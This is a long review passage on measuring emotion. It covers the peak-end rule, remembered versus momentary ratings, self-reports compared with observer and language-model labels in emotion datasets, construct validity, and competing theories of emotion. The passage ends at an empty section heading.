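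*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a second experiment from the same year, which tested the rule with pain. In one trial, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. When they chose which trial to repeat, most picked the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. If the pain was 8 out of 10 at 14°C and 5 at 15°C, the peak-end rule gives the short trial (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 and the long one (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5, so it predicts that people will remember the longer trial as less painful.

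Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from this research. The peak-end score correlated with remembered ratings at 0.58, and the duration of the experience had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted remembered ratings about as well as the peak-end score did. An experience with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too, so these correlations cannot show which rule people follow. The cold-water experiment cannot separate the two rules either, because the milder half-minute lowers both the average and the peak-end score. It is evidence only against the idea that people add up all the pain. People may also combine the two rules. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict remembered discomfort.

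Support for the peak-end rule is more qualified in everyday life. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analysed 131,575 momentary ratings from 1,889 people. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced how people later judged their well-being over the whole period. The size of this influence depended on whether the final question was general or specific, and on whether the researchers defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week.

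*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites two further limits on the influence of an experience's peak and end. In one study, this influence faded sometime between three and seven weeks after the event, and people relied more on general knowledge, which fits the accessibility model. In three national samples, people's ratings of a whole day followed the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and depended little on how the day ended.

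### The gap between remembered and momentary ratings

The **memory-experience gap** is the difference between a remembered rating and the average of the ratings made at the time. Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2021) measured it for everyday eating in *Memorable meals*. For eight days, 103 people, nearly all students, used a phone to record what they ate and rate how much they enjoyed it from 0 to 100. They recorded 2,733 meals and snacks. Afterwards they rated their enjoyment of the whole period from memory, and again four weeks later.

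| | Average rating | People who remembered less enjoyment than they had reported | People who remembered more | Average size of one person's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While eating | 80.4 | | | |
| Recall straight after the eight days | 75.4 | 74 | 29 | 8.0 |
| Recall four weeks later | 79.3 | 51 | 52 | 8.4 |

The researchers had expected people to remember their meals as better than they were, but most remembered them as worse. Four weeks later the difference between the averages had nearly gone, but people were still about eight points out, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the gaps that Villinger and colleagues report for each group. As many people now erred upwards as downwards, so their errors mostly cancelled in the averages. Some of those eight points are probably random error in the recall rating.

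The worst meal of the eight days was the strongest predictor of what people remembered, both immediately and four weeks later. The best meal and the last meal were not significant predictors. For the best meal, this may be partly because almost everyone's scored close to 100, so the scores varied little between people. The analysis controlled for how much people said they generally enjoyed food, but not for their average rating during the study. People with a very low score for their worst meal may therefore partly be those who enjoyed most of their meals less, so the result doesn't prove that one bad meal worsened people's memory of the week.

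The general enjoyment people reported before the study also predicted their recall, as the accessibility model would suggest. But it contributed slightly less after four weeks, whereas the model implies that such beliefs should matter more once the details have faded. In those four weeks, the participants had probably eaten about a hundred more meals, which may have blurred their memory of the original ones.

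Studies disagree about whether and how remembered emotions differ from those reported at the time. *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* summarises a common finding that people remember both pleasant and unpleasant emotions as stronger than they were, and exaggerate the unpleasant ones more. *How Similar Are Students’ Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* also describes the gap as larger for negative feelings. In *Misremembering Solitude*, however, people recalling how they felt when alone underestimated their irritation and tiredness and overestimated their loneliness and calm. Leertouwer and colleagues review comparisons of this kind and list some that found a gap for both positive and negative feelings, some for only one of the two, and some for neither.

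Part of the disagreement probably comes from what happened between the event and the question. *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* explains that people often work out how they felt from how they see the event now. A student who was terrified before an exam and then passed easily may remember being only a little nervous. If she had failed, she might remember the fear as worse than it was. People can therefore remember the same emotion as either weaker or stronger than it was.

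The momentary average is also an imperfect standard. Leertouwer and colleagues point out that researchers assume the sampled moments represent all of a person's experience. If people ignore their phones during arguments, the momentary ratings will miss much of their anger, and an accurate memory of that anger will look exaggerated.

### Rating a recording of oneself

A recording seems to avoid these problems because it shows every moment in order and at full length. The method comes from research on couples in the early 1980s, when the psychologists Robert Levenson and John Gottman filmed married couples talking in a laboratory. Each spouse later watched the video and turned a dial between negative and positive to show what they had felt from moment to moment. Cognitive Atlas' *Video-Mediated Affective Recall*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the same procedure for parents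 and children. Rating the video afterwards leaves the conversation undisturbed, whereas having to turn a dial during a quarrel changes how people quarrel.

Gottman and Levenson published a test of the method's validity in 1985. Spouses' ratings differed between conversations about a conflict and more neutral ones, and partly agreed with trained observers' judgements. The spouses' bodily responses while watching the recording also resembled those during the conversation, which suggests that they partly relived it.

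Researchers in emotion AI adopted the method because it gives a label for every few seconds without interrupting the person. The IEMOCAP actors rated videos of themselves, as did participants in a 2020 dataset of face-to-face conversations by Park and colleagues. *Choose or Fuse Enriching Data Views with Multi label Emotion Dynamics* describes 16 people who played a tense video game and supplied several kinds of emotion label in separate passes. The paper distinguishes labels for a player's current emotion from labels for how that emotion is changing, since a moderately stressed player may be calming down or close to panic.

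Such ratings are retrospective reports with a strong reminder, since the feeling is over by the time people watch the video. They are easy to mistake for momentary reports because the dial moves in time with the video. *A Valid Self-Report is Never Late, Nor is it Early* (Dudzik and Broekens, 2023) mentions the 2020 dataset once among methods that collect feelings as they happen and once among those that reconstruct past feelings.

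The main objection, which El-Tawil and colleagues raise about IEMOCAP, is that speakers watching a recording see themselves as observers do. Suppose a woman stays polite in a debate while growing irritated. When she watches the video, she sees a calm person nodding, and unless she remembers the irritation clearly, she may rate herself as calm. Her label then describes her expression, which strangers could also have labelled.

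This objection weakens part of the evidence from the couples. Spouses' ratings would agree with those of trained observers if spouses reported their feelings accurately and showed them openly, but also if they judged themselves as observers would. The bodily responses are harder to explain this way, though a video of an argument might raise anyone's heart rate, and people who relive an emotion may still rate it incorrectly.

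Psychologists have some indirect evidence that people come to see their past selves from outside. *Time Frame Affects Vantage Point in Episodic and Semantic Autobiographical Memory* describes an experiment that timed people's judgements of themselves in recent and distant memories. For traits that others cannot observe, people made faster judgements in recent memories than in distant ones, while for traits that others can observe, they were faster in distant memories. The experiment did not involve video, so it does not show that watching oneself has the same effect. Researchers could test that directly by asking participants for a rating straight after a conversation and another after they watch the recording, then checking whether the second rating is closer to the observers' labels.

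### Asking too early

Research on memory seems to support asking people about their emotions as soon as possible, but Dudzik and Broekens argue that researchers can also ask too soon. They rely on appraisal theories, which hold that an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event in light of their goals and needs. In the psychologist Klaus Scherer's version, people first register that something has changed, then work out what it means for their goals, and eventually compare it with social norms and their own values. Each step can change the emotion, so a report that interrupts the process may describe an unfinished response.

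Suppose a colleague makes a joke in a meeting and a man laughs. A few seconds later he realises the joke was about him and feels humiliated. He would report amusement if asked straight after the joke, and humiliation if asked a minute later. By the next day, he may have decided the joke was harmless and remember being only mildly annoyed.

Dudzik and Broekens conclude that each type of event has a best time for a report, after the response has settled but while the memory is still fresh. That time should come almost at once for something simple, such as a sudden noise, and later for an event that involves social norms. They offer this as a sketch without measurements, and say that nobody knows how quickly responses settle or memories fade. They recommend that dataset builders record the delay between the event and the report, and collect both an immediate and a later rating for complicated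 events.

Their argument assumes that an emotion settles into a final state and that this state is the one to measure. But whether a report comes too early depends on what it is used for. The man's amusement was real while it lasted. For a system that classifies five seconds of video, "amused" is the right label for his laugh, and "humiliated" would teach the model to associate laughing faces with humiliation. The later label would suit a system that predicts whether he will complain about the colleague.

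### A memory bias that a model can learn

Suppose six people each have a four-minute conversation, and an imaginary device records how unpleasant each minute feels to them, from 0 to 10. They rate the whole conversation from memory afterwards and again the next day. All six follow the peak-end rule, except that in each round one of them gives a rating that is one point off.

| Person | Feeling in each minute | Average feeling | Peak-end score | First rating | Second rating |
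|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 7, 3, 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 2, 3, 3, 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two rounds of ratings correlate at 0.95, which is excellent reliability by the usual standards, but the first ratings correlate with the average feeling at only 0.55. D and C felt equally bad on average, but D's rating is three points higher because D's conversation ended badly. E felt worse than C but gave a lower rating.

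Suppose two models analyse recordings of the conversations, and both detect the feeling in each minute perfectly. One returns the average over the four minutes, and the other returns the mean of the peak and the last minute. The averaging model's output has a correlation of 0.55 with the first ratings, and the peak-end model's has a correlation of 0.98. A developer who chose between them by test score would pick the peak-end model, and a model trained on such labels would learn the peak-end rule without anyone programming it. The training and test labels share the same bias, so a new test set collected in the same way would confirm the choice.

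The peak-end model is the wrong choice only if the developer wants to know how unpleasant the conversations were while they lasted. Leertouwer and colleagues note that people base decisions on what they remember, including whether to seek help or stop a treatment. A company that wants to predict which callers will ring again may therefore do better with the remembered rating. To learn how callers felt during the call, it would need ratings made during at least some of the calls, though collecting them may change the conversation.

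## Comparisons of a person's own label with other people's labels

Other people's judgements might help check self-reports that are misremembered, but speech researchers have mostly used the speaker's own label to check listeners' judgements. When Busso and Narayanan compared the two kinds of label in IEMOCAP in 2008, the field commonly assumed that the emotion listeners perceive is close to the one the speaker means to convey. According to El-Tawil and colleagues, Truong and colleagues found in 2009 that speakers and listeners agree more about valence than about activation, and Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost, who trained models on both kinds of label in 2016, found them hard to reconcile.

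In IEMOCAP and MuSE, speakers agree with listeners less than listeners agree with one another, perhaps partly because listeners all work from the same recording, while the speaker knows things that aren't in the recording.

### Authors and readers of social media posts

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues recruited 123 American social media users, who supplied 729 of their own posts from the previous year. The users ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, using the GoEmotions list of 27 emotions plus neutral. Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the user's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the user on at least two of these. Five language models from 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also labelled every post. The researchers took a majority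 vote within each group and compared it with the user's label.

Cohen's kappa between authors and majority votes ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, for people and models alike. Anger, love and sadness had the highest values, and relief, approval and realization the lowest. Precision, recall and F1, averaged over the emotions, were also low:

| Majority vote of | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 categories | F1, seven broad categories |
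|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Three annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The language models scored higher than people because they ticked more emotions per post and so found more of the authors' emotions, but their choices were no more often right. Majority voting also lowers the human scores. If each of three annotators has an independent 40% chance of ticking an emotion that the author ticked, the chance that at least two tick it is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. The vote therefore finds slightly fewer of the author's emotions than a single reader would.

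Merging the 28 categories into seven raised every score by about 0.15, partly because fewer categories are easier to match by chance. Confusion between similar emotions such as joy and excitement therefore explains only some of the mismatch. Sharing the author's background helped a little. The vote of the similar annotators had a median F1 of 0.29, while the vote of the dissimilar annotators matched none of the author's emotions for at least half the posts. Individual annotators in the two groups scored almost the same, with average F1 scores of 0.30 and 0.28. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race did not change their median F1 of 0.40.

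Annotators' labels matched the writers' own labels best on posts with explicit wording, such as "happy" or "thank you". The matches were among the worst for Reddit replies that annotators read without the rest of the discussion, and for posts that writers labelled neutral despite using emotional language. One writer used a smiley when introducing a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which a stranger could hardly have worked out from the text.

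Li and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot reliably infer an author's private state, but their study provides little evidence about what authors had felt. They asked authors what each post expressed, and some posts were a year old, so the authors were partly acting as readers of their own writing. The researchers also did not test how consistently authors labeled their posts. They judged that 9.2% of the authors' labels had no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them because such labels might still be true. Some may instead have come from participants who rushed through the survey for the $2.50 payment.

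For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland to recall events that had made them feel a particular emotion and that they had posted about with a picture. Participants described the event and labelled both the emotion they had felt and the emotion the post expressed. Three readers then tried to reproduce the participant's answers for each of 1,440 posts. The researchers also used participants' labels for 5,760 other posts to fine-tune a model that takes in text and images. The table gives F1 scores for the emotion expressed in the post.

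| Emotion | One reader against another | One reader against the author | Majority of three readers against the author | Trained model against the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sadness | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Disgust | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Surprise | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
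| Average | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Readers matched one another at only 0.57, so even if the author were just another reader, most of the gap between 0.47 and a perfect match with the author's label would remain. A majority vote of three readers scored almost the same as a single reader, but it should have helped more if random slips by readers were the main problem. The remaining disagreement comes either from an interpretation that readers share and the author does not, or from error in the author's own label. The model's small lead over individual readers should also be interpreted with care, because the model had learned from thousands of authors' labels and the readers had seen none.

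Post authors reported a different main emotion for the event and the post in only 10% of cases. Readers' F1 was 0.25 lower on those posts, but there are too few of them to explain much of the overall mismatch. Excluding them would raise the readers' average F1 only to about 0.50, as a rough estimate. The difference between feeling and expression may well be larger than the study found. It recruited people who had chosen to post about their emotion, so it missed feelings that people hid completely. Post authors also answered both questions in one sitting, which probably made the two answers more alike.

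Readers identified the author's emotion more accurately when they understood the event behind the post. Bagdon and colleagues compared each reader's description of the event with the author's and split the posts into four groups by how similar the descriptions were. Readers' F1 rose from 0.34 in the least similar group to 0.61 in the most similar. Posts that explain the event clearly are probably also clearer about the emotion, so this comparison alone doesn't show that knowing the event helps. There is firmer evidence from a model whose F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60 when it was trained on the authors' event descriptions instead of the posts. Many readers seem to mislabel the emotion because the post leaves out what happened.

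### Customers and annotators

Observers can agree with one another much more than they agree with the person whose emotions they are labelling. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 people write to what they believed was a customer service chatbot. A person actually wrote the replies and steered each conversation towards a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant end. Participants later labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three annotators labelled the same conversations, which contained 838 messages. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 among the annotators but averaged 0.21 between an annotator and the participant.

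The annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly about gratitude (alpha = 0.96), probably because "thank you" is easy to spot. But of the messages that either an annotator or the participant marked as grateful, both marked only 28%, and the annotator alone marked 56%. Customers often say thank you out of politeness. For relief, fear and admiration, only the participant reported the emotion in more than 70% of cases.

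Part of the disagreement may be more about word use than about feelings. Two of the annotators labelled all 2,148 conversations in the corpus, and the third was the paper's main author, so they had ample opportunity to develop shared conventions. In 91% of the cases where the label "desire" was used, only the annotator used it. A customer who asks for a refund wants something, but would probably not call that feeling desire.

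### Speakers and listeners

El-Tawil and colleagues compared speakers' own labels for valence and activation with observers' labels, using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). In IEMOCAP, the CCC was 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. In MuSE, speakers gave one self-report for a whole answer, while observers rated each segment of it. The CCC was −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence when the self-report was compared with the ratings of each segment, and −0.18 and 0.35 when it was compared with the average of those ratings over the answer.

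The researchers then tested whether a model trained on observer labels could predict self-reports in a corpus it had not seen. They trained WavLM, a speech model, on MSP-Podcast and compared its outputs with both kinds of label in IEMOCAP and MuSE:

| Corpus and scale | Speakers against observers | Model against observers | Model against speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
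| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MuSE, activation | −0.18 to −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

On MuSE activation, the model predicts listeners' ratings of a speaker quite well (CCC 0.48) but the speaker's own ratings hardly at all (0.03). The first figure is for short segments and the second for whole answers, but the difference in length does not explain the gap, because averaging the model's outputs over each answer gave a CCC of −0.04 with the self-reports. Models that read a transcript did better on valence, reaching 0.64 against the observers' ratings, but they also did worse against the speakers' own, at about 0.3.

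Further training on self-reports did not solve the problem. El-Tawil and colleagues used the IEMOCAP actors' own labels for this training, then tested the models on MuSE again. The best text model improved from 0.32 to 0.34 on valence and from 0.08 to 0.13 on activation, but WavLM's score fell from 0.26 to 0.04 on valence. Actors' ratings of their own performances may be a poor basis for predicting how students rate their feelings.

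In IEMOCAP, the CCC of 0.78 between speakers' and observers' valence ratings implies that the self-reports have a reliability of at least 0.78², or 0.61, if the speakers' and observers' errors are unrelated. This holds because a CCC is never larger than the Pearson correlation. The errors may be related, however, because the actors watched the same recordings as the observers.

Pooling ratings across speakers could hide a match between speakers' and listeners' ratings in MuSE. Suppose two students each rate their activation on a seven-point scale after each of three answers, and listeners rate the same answers.

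| | Own ratings | Listeners' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Student A, who has a loud voice | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Student B, who has a quiet voice | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |

The listeners follow each student's changes perfectly, so the correlation within each student is 1. Across all six answers it is −0.20, because A sounds more agitated than B but reports less activation. El-Tawil and colleagues calculated their CCCs over all speakers together. With only 28 speakers in MuSE, a few people with unusual voices or rating habits could change the result substantially. Subtracting each speaker's average from both sets of ratings would show how much of the mismatch comes from these differences between speakers.

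### When the content matters to the speaker

The El-Tawil study found that models can predict self-reported valence well when the speaker is talking about something personally important. The language model gpt-oss-20B scored each transcript from 1 to 5 for personal significance, based on questions such as whether the event was real or hypothetical. On MuSE, the CCC between gpt-oss-20B's own valence predictions and the self-reports was 0.80 at level 5, 0.49 at level 4 and near zero at levels 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP, it was 0.70 at level 5, 0.65 at level 4 and about 0.25 at levels 1 and 2.

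The same model scored the significance and made these predictions, so it may have given high scores to transcripts whose emotion it could easily read. This cannot fully explain the result, because two text models that had no part in the scoring did about as well on MuSE at level 5. But all of them read the same words, and a transcript that describes a major event in plain terms is easy for any reader. The IEMOCAP result supports this simpler explanation, because the pattern was much the same even though the speakers were acting and the topics had no real consequences for them.

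A wider spread of feelings about important topics could also produce the pattern. Weddings and bereavements are both highly significant but lie at opposite ends of the valence scale, while talk about breakfast stays near the middle. Suppose the error variance of a self-report is always 1, and the true valence scores have a variance of 0.25 for trivial topics and 4 for important ones. A model that knew every true score would correlate with the self-reports at √(0.25 / 1.25), or 0.45, for trivial topics and at √(4 / 5), or 0.89, for important ones. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence (0.01 on MuSE and −0.14 on IEMOCAP), but this doesn't rule out a wider spread, because very positive and very negative topics cancel out in a correlation. Comparing the variance of the self-reports at each level of significance, or the average error in points, would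 show whether the spread explains the pattern.

The groups may also be small. MuSE has 273 answers, or about 55 per level if they were evenly spread. With 20 answers at a level, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.77 for a correlation of 0.49, and from 0.55 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.80. The researchers tested the differences between levels by repeating each model five times on the same recordings. This shows that the result does not depend on a lucky run, but not whether it would hold for other speakers. The finding is worth following up with a corpus in which speakers rate the significance of each topic themselves.

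### Language models and self-reports

The models Li and colleagues tested are several generations old, and newer ones have predicted some self-reports fairly well. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to predict how American service workers rated their own valence and arousal. The workers had written either a short essay or a list of feeling words in answer to "How are you feeling?" The entry used GPT-5, whose predictions correlated with the self-ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, compared with 0.56 and 0.30 for a simpler baseline built on an older language model.

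This task is easier than reading a stranger's post, because the writers were trying to say how they felt. Still, if the errors in the ratings are unrelated to the text, a correlation of 0.67 implies a reliability of at least about 0.44, so noise makes up at most about 56% of the variance in the valence ratings.

For some writers, GPT-5 also received examples of the same person's earlier texts and ratings. Hryhoryeva and colleagues attribute much of the strong result for arousal to these writers, which would make sense if people use the arousal scale differently. But in the team's development tests, examples from the same person helped little more than examples from other people.

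Exact-match scoring can also miss partial successes. Shu and colleagues hid the emotion words in Reddit posts to make the EXPRESS dataset and tested whether 14 language models, including GPT-4o, could guess them. The models seldom guessed the exact word, but some identified the basic emotion behind it. With 251 possible answers, a model that answers "scared" when the writer wrote "afraid" is marked wrong, although the writer might have chosen either word.

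Models that judge emotion from images can also describe how people look better than how they feel. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model used video to describe the emotions of people taking objects from a robot. Its descriptions had an average similarity of 0.86 to those of outside observers and 0.69 to the participants' own. The gap is hard to interpret because the two figures come from separate studies and the participants reported their emotions only after the task.

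### Students and classroom observers

*Says Who?*, by Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, checked whether students' own labels and observers' labels are each related to anything else. In the study, 124 middle school students played a science game called Crystal Island in class over two days. From time to time a character in the game texted the students to ask how they felt, and they chose from a list, giving 547 self-reports. Meanwhile, two trained observers watched the students one at a time and recorded 1,716 codes for similar emotions.

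The observers coded over 80% of their observations as concentration and about 5% as boredom, while the students reported being focused 28.9% of the time and bored 31.7% of the time. The two sets of labels don't describe the same moments, because the students answered the game's question at particular milestones and the observers moved round the room.

To compare the two kinds of label on equal terms, the researchers trained one set of detectors on the self-reports and another on the observers' codes. Both used the log of each student's actions in the game, such as reading an article or testing a hypothesis. They then ran both sets on the same 15,964 clips of 20 seconds. The correlation between the two detectors for each emotion was 0.24 for happiness, 0.20 for focus, 0.16 for frustration, 0.09 for boredom and 0.01 for confusion. When the detector trained on self-reports predicted boredom,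 the detectors trained on observers' codes were more likely to predict confusion than boredom.

Both boredom detectors were related to other measures of the students:

| Boredom detector trained on | Confidence in science | Interest in the game | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' self-reports | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.23 |
| Observers' codes | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.39 |

Only the values −0.29, −0.31, −0.27 and −0.39 are statistically significant. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that the self-reports reflect lasting motives as well as passing feelings, while observers see what happens in the moment. They argue that both labels can be right, since a student with little confidence may look confused and feel bored.

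The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Two correlations as close as −0.23 and −0.39 may not reliably differ, even if only one is significant. The confidence and interest scores come from questionnaires, so students who answer every question gloomily would create a correlation between those scores and self-reported boredom. The detectors were also weak, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.11 to 0.26 with their own training labels. Two detectors this noisy would correlate poorly even if they measured the same thing.

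### Why a match can be low

When a person's own label and other people's labels agree poorly, the self-report may be noisy, the observers may be poor judges, or the two labels may measure different constructs, such as what someone felt and what they showed. If the errors on the two sides are unrelated, Spearman's correction for attenuation helps distinguish these explanations by estimating the correlation between F, the speaker's true score, and P, the way a clip sounds to listeners on average.

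If the observed correlation is 0.35, like the CCC for valence in MuSE, and the panel average has a reliability of 0.80, the correlation between F and P depends on how reliable the self-reports are. If their reliability is 0.20, F and P correlate at 0.88, and noise in the self-reports is the main reason the observed correlation is low. If it is 0.73, the figure from repeated questions in daily life, F and P correlate at only 0.46, and the speaker and listeners really do differ. The reliability of the MuSE self-reports is unknown, so the 0.35 is consistent with either explanation. The near-zero result for activation cannot show which is correct either.

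Each explanation predicts something different, which suggests what data to collect.

| Explanation | Data to collect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy self-report | Two or more answers from the same person about the same moment | The answers differ, and their average matches the observers better |
| Poor observers | Labels from more observers, from friends of the speaker, and from people who know the context | The match improves |
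| Different constructs | Separate self-reports of what the person felt and what they showed | Observers match the "showed" answer much better than the "felt" answer |

Noise in self-reports is the least tested explanation. None of the comparisons above includes a reliability estimate for people's own labels, though retesting would be easy for posts, which do not change. Li and colleagues could have asked the same writers a month later which emotions their posts expressed.

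The evidence on observers is better. In Bagdon and colleagues' data, combining observers' labels by vote hardly improved their match with people's own labels, so random disagreement among observers can't explain the mismatch. Observers' lack of information probably explains much of it. But more context can improve the match without improving perception, since someone told that a speaker has just come from a funeral can guess sadness without listening to her voice. Testing observers who read only a description of the situation would show how much of the match comes from such guesses.

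Zaki (2009) describes research on how accurately people judge what others say they are feeling. Early studies found no traits of judges that consistently predicted accuracy. Later studies suggested that accuracy depends more on how openly the other person shows emotion. If that holds for emotion corpora, then for speakers who show little emotion, better annotators would not much improve agreement between the speakers' own labels and the annotators' labels. Researchers should check whether this agreement varies more between speakers than between observers.

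Bagdon and colleagues' two questions come closest to directly testing for different constructs, but both asked about past events. A stronger study would ask speakers straight after a conversation what they had felt and what they thought they had shown, and repeat both questions for a random part of the sample. At least five observers would label each clip, and half of them would know the situation. Few existing corpora have both self-assessments and outside ratings. *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025), a survey, marks most of the collections it describes as having only one of the two. Those with both include SEND, a set of 193 videos rated for valence, and a 2024 dataset of 80 people who watched 32 videos each.

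## Tests of whether emotion labels measure emotion

Speakers and observers could agree on every label and still be describing something other than emotion, such as how polite the speaker was. Because psychologists have no instrument to check the labels against, they work out what results a good measure of anger should give and test whether their measure gives them.

### Construct validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of **construct validity** in 1955. Cloos, Ceulemans and Kuppens (2022), in *Development, Validation, and Comparison of Self-Report Measures for Positive and Negative Affect*, explain that the claim that questionnaire answers reflect something unobservable is a hypothesis, which researchers should keep testing and revising. The tests come from theoretical predictions, for example that anger should rise after an insult, fall after an apology and have little to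 do with how long someone's sentences are. Cronbach and Meehl called a web of such expected relationships a nomological network.

A successful prediction supports both the questionnaire and the theory, but a failed one is harder to interpret. The questionnaire may be poor, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may not have produced the intended emotion, for example if an insult didn't offend anyone.

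Samuel Messick argued in 1995 that researchers validate interpretations of scores, and that they need several kinds of evidence to do so. If five listeners rate the anger in a clip 6 out of 7, their rating may be good evidence of how the clip sounds but poor evidence of what the speaker felt. Researchers can judge whether the rating is valid only after they specify what they want to conclude from it.

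### Several emotions, several methods

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations among all the measures. **Convergent evidence** is a high correlation between different measures of the same thing. **Discriminant evidence** is a low correlation between measures of things that should be distinct.

Suppose speakers rate their own anger and fear, and listeners rate the same speakers on both emotions. The table gives the correlations between these ratings in three imaginary datasets. Random error makes up 30% of the variance in every rating, and the datasets differ in what makes up the rest.

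| Ratings compared | Mostly the named emotion | Mostly general unpleasantness | Mostly rating habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own anger and listeners' anger | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Own fear and listeners' fear | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Own anger and own fear | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Listeners' anger and listeners' fear | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Own anger and listeners' fear | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

In two of the datasets, speakers' and listeners' anger ratings have the same correlation, 0.60, so a researcher needs the fear ratings to tell the datasets apart. If everyone is really rating unpleasantness, speakers' anger ratings correlate as strongly with listeners' fear ratings as with listeners' anger ratings. If rating habits dominate, as when some speakers give high numbers to everything, two emotions rated by the same people correlate more strongly than one emotion rated by different people.

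Few emotion datasets have the labels needed for this comparison. Zambrano and colleagues came close to it with classroom detectors trained on self-reported and observed emotions. Boredom failed the test because the detector for self-reported boredom matched the detector for observed confusion better than the detector for observed boredom.

Anger and fear are both unpleasant, so some correlation between them is reasonable even if every label is accurate. How much is reasonable depends on one's theory of emotion.

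### What theories of emotion predict

Psychologists disagree about what emotions are. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding of emotion*, a 2025 review, lists four views of emotions, as innate responses, mental constructs, evaluations of events, or self-organising states. The debate about emotion-recognition AI is mostly between the first two.

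**Basic emotion theory**, whose best-known proponent is the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that a small set of emotions is innate and that each has its own signature. *The Jingle and Jangle of Emotion Assessment* (Weidman, Steckler and Tracy, 2017) summarises some of the evidence. Studies have found that people in different cultures recognise expressions of ten emotions, including anger, fear, pride and embarrassment. Brain imaging has linked anger, fear, happiness and sadness to four different patterns of activity. If the theory is right, researchers can in principle validate a self-report of fear by checking it against the signature of fear.

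Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, argues in her **theory of constructed emotion** that the brain builds an emotion and its expression in the moment, using context and past experience. On this view, emotions have no fixed signatures, and one angry person may bang the table while another goes quiet. The news site InternetUA, in *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), cites a 2026 article by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* as reporting that people in Western studies scowl in only 35% of the cases in which they are angry.

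That figure rules out the claim that anger always produces a scowl. Defenders of basic emotions can answer that people suppress their expressions, and that 35% may still be far above the rate for people who are not angry. Barrett expects weak links between feelings and faces, but careless measurement would also produce them. A better test of her view would be whether faces become easier to interpret once a researcher knows the situation and the person's history.

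Machine learning has not settled the argument. According to InternetUA, Barrett and her co-authors examined machine-learning studies from both sides and concluded that the models had only reproduced the researchers' assumptions. For example, a model trained on actors who scowl whenever the script calls for anger will learn to treat scowling as a reliable sign of anger. Barrett and her co-authors recommend analysing the same varied data under different theories, with voice, words and context included.

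Others have tried to combine the theories. Van Heijst and colleagues, for example, proposed that basic emotion theory explains states of the body while constructed emotion theory explains feelings. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling*. If the proposal were right, heart rate and self-reports would measure different constructs, and a low correlation between them would be no reason to doubt either.

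Such disputes reach the courts. Melissa Lucio was sentenced to death in Texas in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze showed guilt. The conclusion by Barrett and her colleagues that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face helped to halt her execution in 2022, but an appeals court refused this year to overturn her conviction.

### Is a person's own report the final authority?

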